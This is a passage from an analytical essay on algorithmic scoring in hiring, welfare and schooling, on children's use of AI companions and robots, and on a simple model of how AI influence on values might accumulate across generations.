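Workers already find such software hard to avoid. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, in which 90% of the American managers polled had at least one tool for managing staff by algorithm. The figure was 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. The survey figures don't show how much these tools decide, which depends on what people do with the output.

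### Automated decisions and scores

Some software makes the decision itself, as when a lender's website rejects a loan application within seconds, without any employee seeing it. Other software gives a score to an official, who decides. The official can correct the software's mistakes, but may not because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Checking an algorithm's recommendations is harder when staff have little time. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring software from the company pymetrics and reports an average of 2,404 applications per position. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each would need about 120 hours. The software marked about 42% of applications "do not recommend". The employer still officially decides whom to interview, but the researchers count this mark as a rejection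 because a recruiter is unlikely to consider those applications further.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students became warier of a bad adviser when they learned the correct answers. Recruiters get only some of this feedback, because they see how the people they hired turned out but not how the people they rejected would have done. Fear of blame may also discourage officials from disagreeing with the software. A caseworker who ignores a high risk score will have to explain herself if a child is later hurt, while a colleague who followed the score can cite it in her defence. A human reviewer is therefore most useful if she has time, permission to disagree and information that the software lacks.

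### When many employers share a score

Suppose ten employers each reject 70% of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same applicant is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

If ten employers each reject 70% of applicants and decide independently, about 3 in 100 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by every one. If all ten use the same score and the same cutoff, 70 in 100 will be. Each employer rejects 70% in both cases, so none of them could detect the difference from its own records.

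Researchers call this reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". It can lead to what *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls "outcome homogenization", in which certain people receive the same bad result everywhere. Real employers fall somewhere between the two extremes, and the pymetrics records, which cover December 2018 to December 2022, give an idea of where.

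Employers that use pymetrics have job applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random players. The model recommends applicants whose play is similar enough to the employees'. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance can also affect applications to its other clients.

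Most of the 3.4 million applicants applied for one position, but more than half a million applied for several. The table compares the share of this second group that the software rejected every time with the shares at the two extremes. Both extremes are calculated as if every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average across all applications.

| Positions applied for | Rejected by all, if decisions were independent | Rejected by all, as measured | Rejected by all, if every position used one score |
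|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 3% | 10% | about 42% |
| 10 | about 0.02% | 4% | about 42% |

Repeated rejection was therefore much more common than chance would produce, but much rarer than if a single score had decided every application. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the rate expected by chance from each position's own rejection rate, and the measured rate was higher for every number of applications. The 1,746 positions used 555 models between them, but only 42 models served more than one employer, and very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies.

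The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models to see what would have happened if they had applied everywhere. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to jobs connected to those they had actually sought. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below one in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even a recommendation only brings an applicant to a recruiter's attention.

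Some of this overlap might have occurred without shared software, because real applicants differ in ability and ten human recruiters working separately might all reject the weakest. Bommasani and colleagues argue against this explanation by comparing their data with an earlier study that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that study almost exactly matched the rate expected if each company decided independently. But the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the overlap is due to the software.

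Employers can also lose by sharing an algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, shows that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method. Firms with separate methods make different mistakes, so one may hire a good applicant whom another missed. The effect on applicants is less clear. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a model in which a shared algorithm leaves firms worse off but can make applicants better off on average. Even if applicants gain on average, some may still be rejected by every employer.

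### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2005, the Netherlands introduced a childcare allowance that parents claimed from the tax office. As politicians demanded tougher action against fraud, the office began to treat small administrative errors as evidence of cheating. It used a risk-scoring model to select some claims for checking, but officials' actions afterwards caused much of the damage.

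*Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by the national statistics agency CBS, describes an "all or nothing" approach in which the office reclaimed the whole year's allowance if a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay her full share of the childcare costs. The office also denied suitable payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the report of the independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, says parents had no chance to defend themselves. They were subject to unchecked power of the kind Pettit calls domination.

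Parents and campaigners complained for years, but the government did little until journalists publicised the problem from autumn 2018. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021, and the next cabinet accepted that there had been institutional racism at the tax office. About 20,000 parents later received compensation wrongly, according to an investigation by the newspaper NRC (NL Times, 2026). The ministry did not explicitly deny this but said it could not establish the number without reassessing every file.

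The scandal also affected claimants' children. The commission describes debts that led to evictions, job losses and separations, and children who ran the household, stole food or left school early. Courts placed some of them in care. CBS estimates that 2,090 children of affected parents were forcibly separated from them between January 2015 and June 2022, about 3% of the children in these families. *Far more children taken from homes of victims in tax office* (NL Times, 2022) adds that 645 of them were still living away from their parents or guardians at the end of that period. Justice ministry lists give a higher number, 3,532, but no dates, so some of those children may have left home before their parents' troubles with the tax office began.

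Researchers disagree about how many of these separations the scandal caused. CBS found that affected families had more child-protection orders than other claimants even before the tax office wronged them, partly because they were more often poor or headed by a single parent. When it compared them with similar families who had also claimed the allowance, it found no evidence that the scandal raised the number further. The commission, which formally interviewed 35 children and 64 parents, concluded that in almost every family it spoke to, the scandal had done enough harm to eventually lead to a child's removal.

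Both studies have gaps. CBS could include fewer than 5,000 of the more than 25,000 registered victims, did not know how much money each had lost, and counted all child-protection orders, including those that left the child at home. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said the study could not show how many children had been removed because of the scandal, since the group was too small. The commission's interviews show how debt broke up particular families, but not how many families with similar debts stayed together. A third study, reported by the Dutch health news site Skipr, reviewed 397 children's court files and found that judges had never removed a child solely because of financial problems. Debt could still have contributed to the neglect or conflict that the judges cited.

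The scandal changed some children's lives as much as any decision a parent could make. It was not control in Dennett's sense, because nobody at the tax office intended what happened to the children, and the office could not have chosen a different future for them. The scandal shows that institutions can do lasting damage with a score and harsh rules even if they have no plan for the people affected.

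### Exam grades and dropout scores

England corrected a harmful algorithm much faster. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel exams in 2020, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated A-level grades with a statistical model. Teachers ranked their pupils in each subject, and the model mostly fitted the ranking to the school's past results. A brilliant pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a grade because of how earlier pupils had done. Pupils protested when the results came out in August, and within days the government replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' own wherever those were higher.

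The difference in speed probably had much to do with who could see the problem. English pupils all received their grades on the same day, and many discovered that their teachers had recommended higher ones. Dutch parents received separate letters over many years. Many were ashamed to be taken for fraudsters, and some hid the accusation from their friends and children.

The scores that schools use can also have too little effect. Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The software used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including test scores, race and family income, to predict whether the pupil would finish high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of pupils' names, each marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk, according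 to The Markup (2023), an American news site that investigates technology.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk. A teacher who assumed that a pupil rated high-risk would not graduate on time would therefore usually have been wrong.

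To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. These pupils were almost alike apart from the label, so any difference in graduation was probably due to how schools responded to it. The higher-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so the system may have had no effect. An earlier randomised trial of similar systems in 73 schools also found little effect, apart from a small drop in chronic absence.

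One likely reason is that a prediction helps a pupil only if the school acts on it. The state recommended that schools help high-risk pupils first but did not require it, gave them no firm instructions on what to do, and kept no systematic record of what they did. An institution that scores every child may therefore know a good deal about their prospects but have little influence on them. Perdomo and colleagues also show that schools hardly needed individual scores. Just five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and information about schools and districts would have identified pupils for help at least as well. Perdomo told The Markup that using this information would also be more useful in practice.

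### Child-welfare scores that staff override

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone reports a child who may be at risk, the tool uses public records to score the family, and a staff member decides whether the county should investigate. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered using predictive software in child welfare.

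The staff did not always follow the score. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and found that the staff's decisions produced a smaller gap between Black and white families. The county sent the researchers a corrected dataset after they had finished their original paper, and this main finding held when they repeated the analysis.

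*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that child-welfare staff were less likely to follow a tool's recommendation when it displayed the wrong score than when the score was right, even though they could not see the correct one. It also found that staff's willingness to follow the tool did not differ by race in a way that would have added to earlier injustices. Automation bias is therefore not inevitable. However, staff who screen child-welfare reports have other information, such as what the caller said, whereas a recruiter with 2,404 applications may know little about most applicants beyond the recommendation.

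A smaller racial gap does not prove that the decisions were better. Staff may have spared Black families needless investigations, or they may have missed some children who needed help. Comparing investigation rates cannot distinguish between the two. The override evidence does show that the tool's owner could not determine which families the county investigated just by changing the scores.

### The case for scores

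Officials who decide without software are also biased and inconsistent. Two caseworkers may treat the same report differently, and one caseworker may judge it differently on a busy Friday. Families have no more control over these decisions than over decisions based on an algorithm's score.

Risk scores can also make staff decisions fairer. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which giving staff access to risk scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The researchers suggest that the scores may have prompted staff to compare low-risk Black children with other low-risk children instead of relying on stereotypes. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but every estimate showed one, and it may have been large enough to eliminate the disparity.

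This fits the Allegheny findings better than it may seem. Staff there improved on what the tool would have done alone, while the tool in the experiment improved on what staff did alone. Each could correct some of the other's errors because staff still made the decision.

Software is also easier to inspect than a person. Bommasani and colleagues could run the same applicants through hundreds of hiring models, which no researcher could do with hundreds of recruiters. They found discrimination that did not appear in the averages. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is too large to be chance. The company pymetrics had tried to remove such bias from every model, and its software passed this test for all positions combined. But about 11% of individual positions failed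 it for Black applicants and 5% for Asian applicants.

For comparison, the researchers who sent out the invented applications found that employers discriminated against people with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The two figures measure different things, so we can't tell from them whether software or recruiters discriminate more. But going back to human recruiters probably wouldn't end discrimination.

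Inspection also requires the owner's cooperation, so the advantage of software is real only where someone independent has the right to inspect it. Bommasani and colleagues needed an agreement with pymetrics to get the records, and a rejected applicant usually has no way to rerun the model on her own answers.

### What the law allows people to contest

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and challenge the decision.

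The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could have an employee approve every score without reading the file. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just because another company sends the rejection letter, though courts still have to decide how much reliance counts as "strong".

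The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the systems themselves. It classes many of those used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits as high-risk, and requires safeguards such as record-keeping and human oversight. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, European applicants have to rely mainly on privacy and discrimination law.

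American rules vary from place to place. New York City passed a law on hiring algorithms in 2021, but research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that it had limited effect, partly because employers have discretion over whether it applies to them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a stricter law, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not fire or discipline anyone solely on the basis of an automated system, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*.

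If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must confirm the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't confirm it or finds it misleading. The employer must also tell the worker about the system in writing and, if she asks, describe the data it used about her. This review requires more than signing off on a score. But the law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might avoid the stricter duties by claiming that the software was only one of several considerations.

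The law also does not protect job applicants. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a broader version, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. The version he signed protects workers whom software selects for dismissal. A school-leaver whose application the same kind of software rejects ten times may not know that there is anything to contest.

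## Children who grow up with AI companions, toys and robots

A four-year-old who talks to a plush bear every night has few settled preferences for the bear to override. She will learn all her later preferences from someone or something. Her parents choose her language, food and school, usually without asking her. So the fifth premise, that the influence begins in childhood, is not alarming just because a machine helps to shape a child. Anyone alarmed by it has to explain how shaping a child differs from closing off her future choices.

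### When an upbringing closes off a life

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. A six-year-old cannot yet use her right to choose a career or a husband, but adults can violate it in advance, for example by never teaching her to read. Taken literally, a right to an open future is too demanding for parents to meet. Spending every afternoon at the piano will probably keep a girl from becoming a gymnast, but if she tries everything she may end up good at nothing. A more workable version is that a child should reach adulthood with several different kinds of life open to her and the ability to compare them.

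The social theorist Jon Elster made the fable of the fox and the grapes famous among philosophers. The fox cannot reach the grapes, so it decides that they are sour. This is an adaptive preference, meaning one produced by a lack of options. One way to test such a preference is to put the grapes within reach and see whether the fox still refuses them. The test works less well for people who have only ever known one way of living, since they may refuse another just because it is strange. They would need time to get used to it first.

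Suppose a girl grows up in a devout family, goes to a religious school and expects to marry within the faith. Her future stays fairly open if she gets a full education and knows people who live differently, because she could leave, even if it hurt her parents. It does not stay open if she finishes school unable to earn a living, or if leaving would mean losing everyone she knows. Her faith isn't necessarily an adaptive preference, since many adults keep the religion of their childhood after getting to know the alternatives.

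An elite gymnastics academy may take up even more of a child's time. But her parents can see what she is giving up, and her career will probably end while she is young enough to start another, if the academy has educated her. It is harder to judge whether she loves the sport, because all her friends are gymnasts and adults may never have praised her for anything else. Her parents would learn more about what she wants from a year away than from anything she says while she is there.

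A chatbot could open up a child's future, for example if the girl in the devout family asks it questions that she dare not ask at home. But a child whose main confidant is a chatbot may become less able to use the options she has, even though it puts no school or job out of her reach. Friendship takes practice with people who get bored, disagree and want something in return, and she gets less of that practice if she confides only in a chatbot. She may also prefer the chatbot because she has few alternatives. A boy who says he would rather talk to ChatGPT than to his classmates may say so because they ignore him, and one good friend might change his mind. Parents also know when they have chosen a church or an academy, but they may not notice that a homework helper has become a confidant.

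### How many children confide in AI

The most quoted figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The group, which wants the law to keep minors off these products, put the higher number in the headline of its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, 2025).

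The survey defined companions broadly, however. It counted ChatGPT and Claude if a teenager used them as companions, even just to chat about their interests. When Robb and Mann asked teenagers how they used or viewed companions, 46% described them as a tool or program. Only 9% described one as a friend or best friend, and 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious conversations.

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked about particular uses of chatbots instead. In their Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. Robb and Mann, whose survey was worded differently, also found that 12% had used AI for emotional or mental health support. That figure, about one American teenager in eight, is a better guide than the 72% to how many confide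 in AI.

Robb and Mann found that 80% of teenagers who use AI companions spend more time with their friends than with AI, while 6% spend more time with AI. Among all the teenagers, 67% found conversations with AI less satisfying than conversations with friends, and half distrusted its advice. Robb and Mann also asked these last two questions of the 28% who had never used a companion, so some of the negative answers came from teenagers who had not tried one. A third of users had discussed a serious matter with AI instead of a person, though about half of these had done so only once or twice.

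Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, who were asked whom they would go to first about various subjects.

| Subject | Would ask a trusted adult first | Would ask an AI chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 58% | 23% |
| Health or body | 73% | 12% |
| Decisions about the future | 75% | 5% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 5% |

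Most of the others would go to a friend about their feelings (32%) or their future (14%). Far fewer children would turn to a chatbot than to a person on these subjects, which matter most to the claim about the next generation. Still, 64% of the 16- and 17-year-olds who used AI had asked it for advice on decisions about their future or goals. A girl who talks to her mother about university and then asks ChatGPT is in both groups, and the survey doesn't show whose advice she follows.

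Children with less support from other people rely on chatbots more. Among those who often felt lonely, 14% would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who rarely or never did. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025), a British report, describes vulnerable children, such as those with special educational needs, seeking advice and friendship from chatbots. We would expect this if the preference for AI is often adaptive. But heavy use could also make children lonelier, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that whether the loneliness or the heavy use comes first cannot be determined from a single survey.

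In Britain, *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 have used AI. Of those, 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend", or about 6% of all children in that age group. Ofcom's own summary, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), gives 11% as the share of all children, apparently by mistake.

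In the American survey, one in five children who used AI thought a month without it would be very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of those who used it daily. Only a test in which they went without AI would show whether they are right. They could easily be wrong, as the Turkish pupils who practised with GPT-4 were about how much they had learned.

Children's distrust of AI may also protect them less than it seems. Only 35% of the children in the American survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false, while 42% believed that it can. Even the adult students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues often followed a chatbot they had begun to doubt, and children have less knowledge to check its answers against. Parents can help only if they know that their child is using a chatbot. McClain and colleagues found that about half of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, compared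 with the 64% of teenagers who said they did.

### Robots that give wrong answers

Experiments with robots can measure what children do, which surveys cannot. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's test, in which people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. According to Gizmodo, 60 adults took the test alone, with three other people or with three small humanoid Nao robots. In two of every three rounds, the companions all gave the same wrong answer. Adults often went along with the people but not with the robots. When the researchers repeated the study with children aged seven to nine, the children went along with the robots.

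Vollmer told the science journalist Bruce Bower that children may see a robot as "a social character" rather than a machine. If so, they may be treating it much as they treat one another. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites an experiment by Walker and Andrade in which 85% of children aged three to five deferred to three classmates who gave a wrong answer, as did 42% of those aged six to eight. The robots' influence is therefore not unusual in itself, but it is new for a company to make a child's companions and decide what they say.

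A child who repeats a wrong answer doesn't necessarily believe it. In an experiment by Corriveau and Harris, cited in the same paper, children agreed aloud with adults who had picked the wrong line as the longest. But when the children needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit, they relied on what they saw. The children in Vollmer's study may similarly have agreed with the robots out of politeness. But according to the paper's title, conformity in six-year-olds can last at least a day, so politeness may not fully explain their agreement.

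Later research has made the contrast between children and adults less clear. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* cites one study in which people did not conform to a group of robots and others in which both children and adults did. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of how students respond to a robot's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, suggests a possible reason. People can follow a group because they want to fit in, or because they are unsure and treat its answer as evidence. The paper cites research in which people wanted to fit in with humans more than with machines, but gave answers from humans, robots and computers about equal weight as evidence. A child may therefore stop caring what a robot thinks of her as she grows up, yet still rely on it when she doesn't know the answer.

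The robots' influence was weaker in an ordinary school. In *Who will you imitate?*, children played an imitation game with a Nao robot that sometimes made odd movements. Afterwards, they said they had copied these movements more than video recordings showed. The researchers suspect the children gave the answer they thought was right. Children could answer surveys about AI in the same way, perhaps playing down a friendship with a chatbot if they think adults disapprove.

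A talking bear might influence a child less than these robots did, because it is a single voice rather than a unanimous group of three, and she can put it away. It might also influence her more, because she may talk to it every night for years, about subjects much less clear than the length of a line. The experimenters chose which wrong answer the robots gave, so they had some control, in Dennett's sense, over what a child said in that round. To control her life, a toy company would need similar power over matters she cares about, and would have to keep it as she outgrew the bear.

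### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer than the experiments did. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented personalities, such as fictional characters and romantic partners. About a year later, they managed to survey 439 of them again. All the participants were adults, with an average age of 30 at the start, so the study is only indirect evidence about children.

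People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use chatbots more for companionship a year later and to tell them more about themselves. This was true even after the researchers accounted for how much they had used the app for companionship at the start. If the same is true of children, a homework helper could gradually become a confidant. But a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up had stopped using chatbots altogether.

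Greater use at the start had no direct association with lower well-being a year later. The associations that Zhang and colleagues did find were indirect and very small. People who were more engaged with chatbots at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The size of this indirect association is the product of its two parts. For intensity of use, it is roughly

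−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

These numbers are in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically differ from the average. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route.

The researchers measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, and had not asked about time with people at the start. Someone who lost a partner that year might see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot caused none of it. The researchers adjusted for each person's earlier well-being, but this would not remove the effect of a later event.

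Another serious problem is that 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on the website that had recruited them. The heaviest users and people with higher well-being at the start were the least likely to return. The study makes companions look worse than they are if the missing heavy users were doing well, and better if they were doing badly. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but acknowledge that they could not remove this bias entirely.

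A small average effect can also hide severe harm to a few people. Robb and Mann cite the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become emotionally attached to an AI companion. Neither this one death nor a survey of adults who were well enough to answer it a year later can show how often companions endanger children.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest an effect that their survey could not measure. Someone who spends her evenings with a chatbot is less available to her friends, so they lose company even if they never use one. In a school class, a child who dislikes chatbots might find fewer people to talk to at lunchtime because of her classmates' choices, and so have more reason to try one herself.

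### Warnings about machines and the memory of earlier alarms

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believes that chatbots interfere with how children learn to tell people from things. A news agency report in TechCentral.ie on her book *Artificial Intimacy* describes interviews with parents whose children are convinced that there is a person inside the computer or phone. Turkle calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy" and considers people's bonds with them an "existential" risk. Her interviews show that some children believe this, but not how many or for how long. Young children also talk to dolls as if they were alive and grow out of it, but chatbots answer, so children may take longer to discover that nobody is inside.

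Dana Suskind, a surgeon who gives deaf children cochlear implants, noticed that some of her patients learned to talk easily once they could hear, while others struggled. She concluded that young children also need a great deal of back-and-forth conversation with the adults who look after them. WXXI News' *The Trojan Teddy Bear* describes her fear that AI will replace some of this conversation. She compares AI to fruit snacks, which can make real fruit taste less sweet. A child used to an endlessly patient, always approving companion may find other children disappointing.

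A sceptic could reply that adults have feared for children's minds before. Suskind herself traces the technologies parents have used to carry or occupy their children, from prehistoric slings to television and tablets, and many of these met with similar alarm. A sceptic can add that the evidence against AI companions resembles the evidence against earlier technologies. It comes largely from surveys in which unhappy children use the technology more, and these don't show whether the technology made them unhappy.

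Past false alarms are a good reason to demand better evidence, but they do not show that AI is harmless. Suskind relies on psychologist Patricia Kuhl's "social gate" hypothesis, which holds that children's brains are primed to learn through social interaction. Babies learn language much better from a live person than from a screen, apparently because a screen does not respond to them. Suskind argues that AI can open this gate where television could not. If she is right, we can infer little about AI from the fact that a generation survived television.

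The same hypothesis also gives parents a reason to want AI, because a machine that opens the gate could teach as well as harm. Suskind accepts that AI tutors might help some children as long as they do not replace people, and she advises parents to keep AI away from children mainly in their first years. She warns against engineering a substitute for something nobody fully understands, citing an early infant formula that the chemist Justus von Liebig created in the nineteenth century to imitate human milk. When a French physician tested it on four newborns, all four died within days. But later formulas have fed a great many healthy babies, so the example supports testing substitutes carefully more than it supports giving up on them.

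No one has yet followed children who use today's chatbots and AI toys from early childhood to adulthood, because the products are too new. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a child who turned four that month is now seven and will turn 18 in 2036. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey over the coming years, but with different children each time, so the results will show differences between years but not how any one child changes.

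Ofcom's *Children's Media Use and Attitudes* (2026) describes a British project that has filmed interviews with children every year since 2014, keeping the same group as far as possible. The group currently has 17 children aged 8 to 17. Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives* (2026) reports that every child in the latest round had taken part before. Interviews like these can show how a chatbot enters a particular child's life. But the project starts after early childhood and ends before adulthood, and 17 children are too few to separate the effects of AI from everything else that happens to them.

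A larger study would need children who grow up without these systems, and they may be hard to find. Researchers could hardly keep thousands of families from using AI for 14 years. They might instead compare places that restrict minors' access to AI companions with places that don't, but children in both would still encounter AI elsewhere. In the American survey, 75% of all children had seen AI summaries in search results, and 44% of those who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet.

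## How machine influence could pass from one generation to the next

An influence can last for generations without accumulating. Sugary drinks damage the teeth of one generation after another, but children don't inherit their parents' tooth decay. The loss of a minority language does accumulate, because parents who speak it badly pass on less of it than they received. Each generation starts from where the last one ended, and the language can vanish within a few generations.

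The sixth premise, that AI's influence accumulates across generations, holds only if parents pass that influence on to their children, as happens with the loss of a language. Suppose a girl who confided in a talking toy bear grows up and buys one for her daughter. The second bear adds to the effect of the first if the daughter learns her first values from her mother, who learned some of them from a bear, but it only repeats that effect if the daughter learns them from people whom AI never influenced.

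### Parents, peers and machines

Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modelled how culture passes between people in a 1981 book. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* cites them for distinguishing three routes. Transmission is vertical when children learn from their parents, oblique when they learn from other members of the previous generation, such as teachers, and horizontal when they learn from peers. A belief can therefore spread through a school in a week even if no parent holds it, whereas human genes pass only from parents to children.

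A chatbot fits none of these routes neatly. Like a teacher, it passes on what older people wrote. But companies also train it on ratings from recent users, many of them close to the child's age, which makes it a little like a peer. Millions of children can also talk to the same model, whereas a teacher may have thirty pupils.

*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines machine culture as culture that machines generate or mediate. On the usual account, culture evolves because new ideas appear (variation), people pass them on (transmission), and some catch on while others fade (selection). The paper argues that intelligent machines are changing all three. For example, recommender systems alter what people learn from one another, and chatbots are a new means of transmission.

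The best-known machine-made variation comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, learned partly by playing against itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes its Move 37, which the program estimated a human player had a 1-in-10,000 chance of making. The paper also cites Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, who argue that large AI models resemble markets, bureaucracies and the printing press more than intelligent agents, because they summarise and reorganise what people have already produced. If so, AI could change a culture as thoroughly as printing did without controlling it, and without anyone choosing the result.

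*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that human preferences also shape how machine behaviour evolves. Any account of influence over several generations has to include both machines' influence on people and people's influence on machines.

### A model of accumulating influence

A simple model shows how much difference accumulation makes. Let p be the share of one generation that holds some value, such as the belief that people should marry. Let a be the weight of AI in bringing up the next generation, from 0 to 1, and let q be the share that would hold the value if AI alone brought them up. The share in the next generation is then

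p′ = (1 − a)p + aq

Suppose 90% of people hold the value at first, AI has a fifth of the weight in upbringing (a = 0.2), and it promotes the value to only 30% of children. The share in the next generation is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. It stays at 78% if every later generation gets the rest of its upbringing from the original culture, but keeps falling if each generation gets the rest from the one before.

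| Generations brought up with AI | Share holding the value, if the influence only repeats | Share holding the value, if it accumulates | Weight left to the original culture, if it accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 51% |
| 10 | 78% | 36% | 11% |

The last column is 0.8 raised to the number of generations. An AI system with a modest role in upbringing could displace most of a culture, but only if it kept influencing children in the same direction. Ten generations is at least two centuries, and companies now replace their models within months. If q rose in one generation and fell in the next, the effects would partly cancel.

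The value of *a* is also a guess. In the Common Sense Media survey, 5% of American children would take their feelings to a chatbot first, but that figure doesn't measure how much weight chatbots have in their upbringing, because a child might ask a chatbot every day and ignore it, or ask once and remember the answer for life.

### When the AI learns from the people it teaches

So far the AI's target has been fixed, but real models learn from people. Let b measure how closely the AI copies the values people hold now, and let r be a target from outside, such as the share that a company or government would prefer. Then

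q = bp + (1 − b)r

Putting this into the first equation gives

p′ = [1 − a(1 − b)]p + a(1 − b)r

The pull towards the outside target is now a(1 − b) per generation. If AI does half of the upbringing (a = 0.5) and its values are 80% copied from people (b = 0.8), the pull is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. That is half the pull in the first example, even though AI's share of the upbringing is two and a half times as large. The original culture would keep 73% of its weight after three generations and 35% after ten.

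If the AI only mirrors people (b = 1), the pull is zero, and the share holding the value never changes, even if AI does nearly all of the upbringing. Whether AI influence accumulates therefore depends as much on where an AI's values come from as on how many hours children spend with it. If the AI copies people most of the time but not always (b just below 1), the share drifts more slowly, but it still eventually approaches r as long as AI has some weight.

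An AI that only reflected existing values could still do harm by preserving ones that people would otherwise have abandoned. Suppose that some prejudice would become 10 percentage points less common in the next generation if only parents and peers influenced children. An AI that had half the influence on their upbringing and faithfully copied the older generation's values would cut that drop to 5 points.

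The model leaves out much of what makes generations differ. Teenagers rebel, and some may reject a value because the family chatbot promotes it, which would push the share away from the AI's target. The model also omits competition between AI systems. If half of all children used an AI that promoted marriage to everyone and half used one that promoted it to nobody, the average target would be 50% and neither company would get what it wanted, though the generation might split into two camps. The value of b could also change. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis includes culture among the things people could lose influence over, so in this model it would predict a fall in b.

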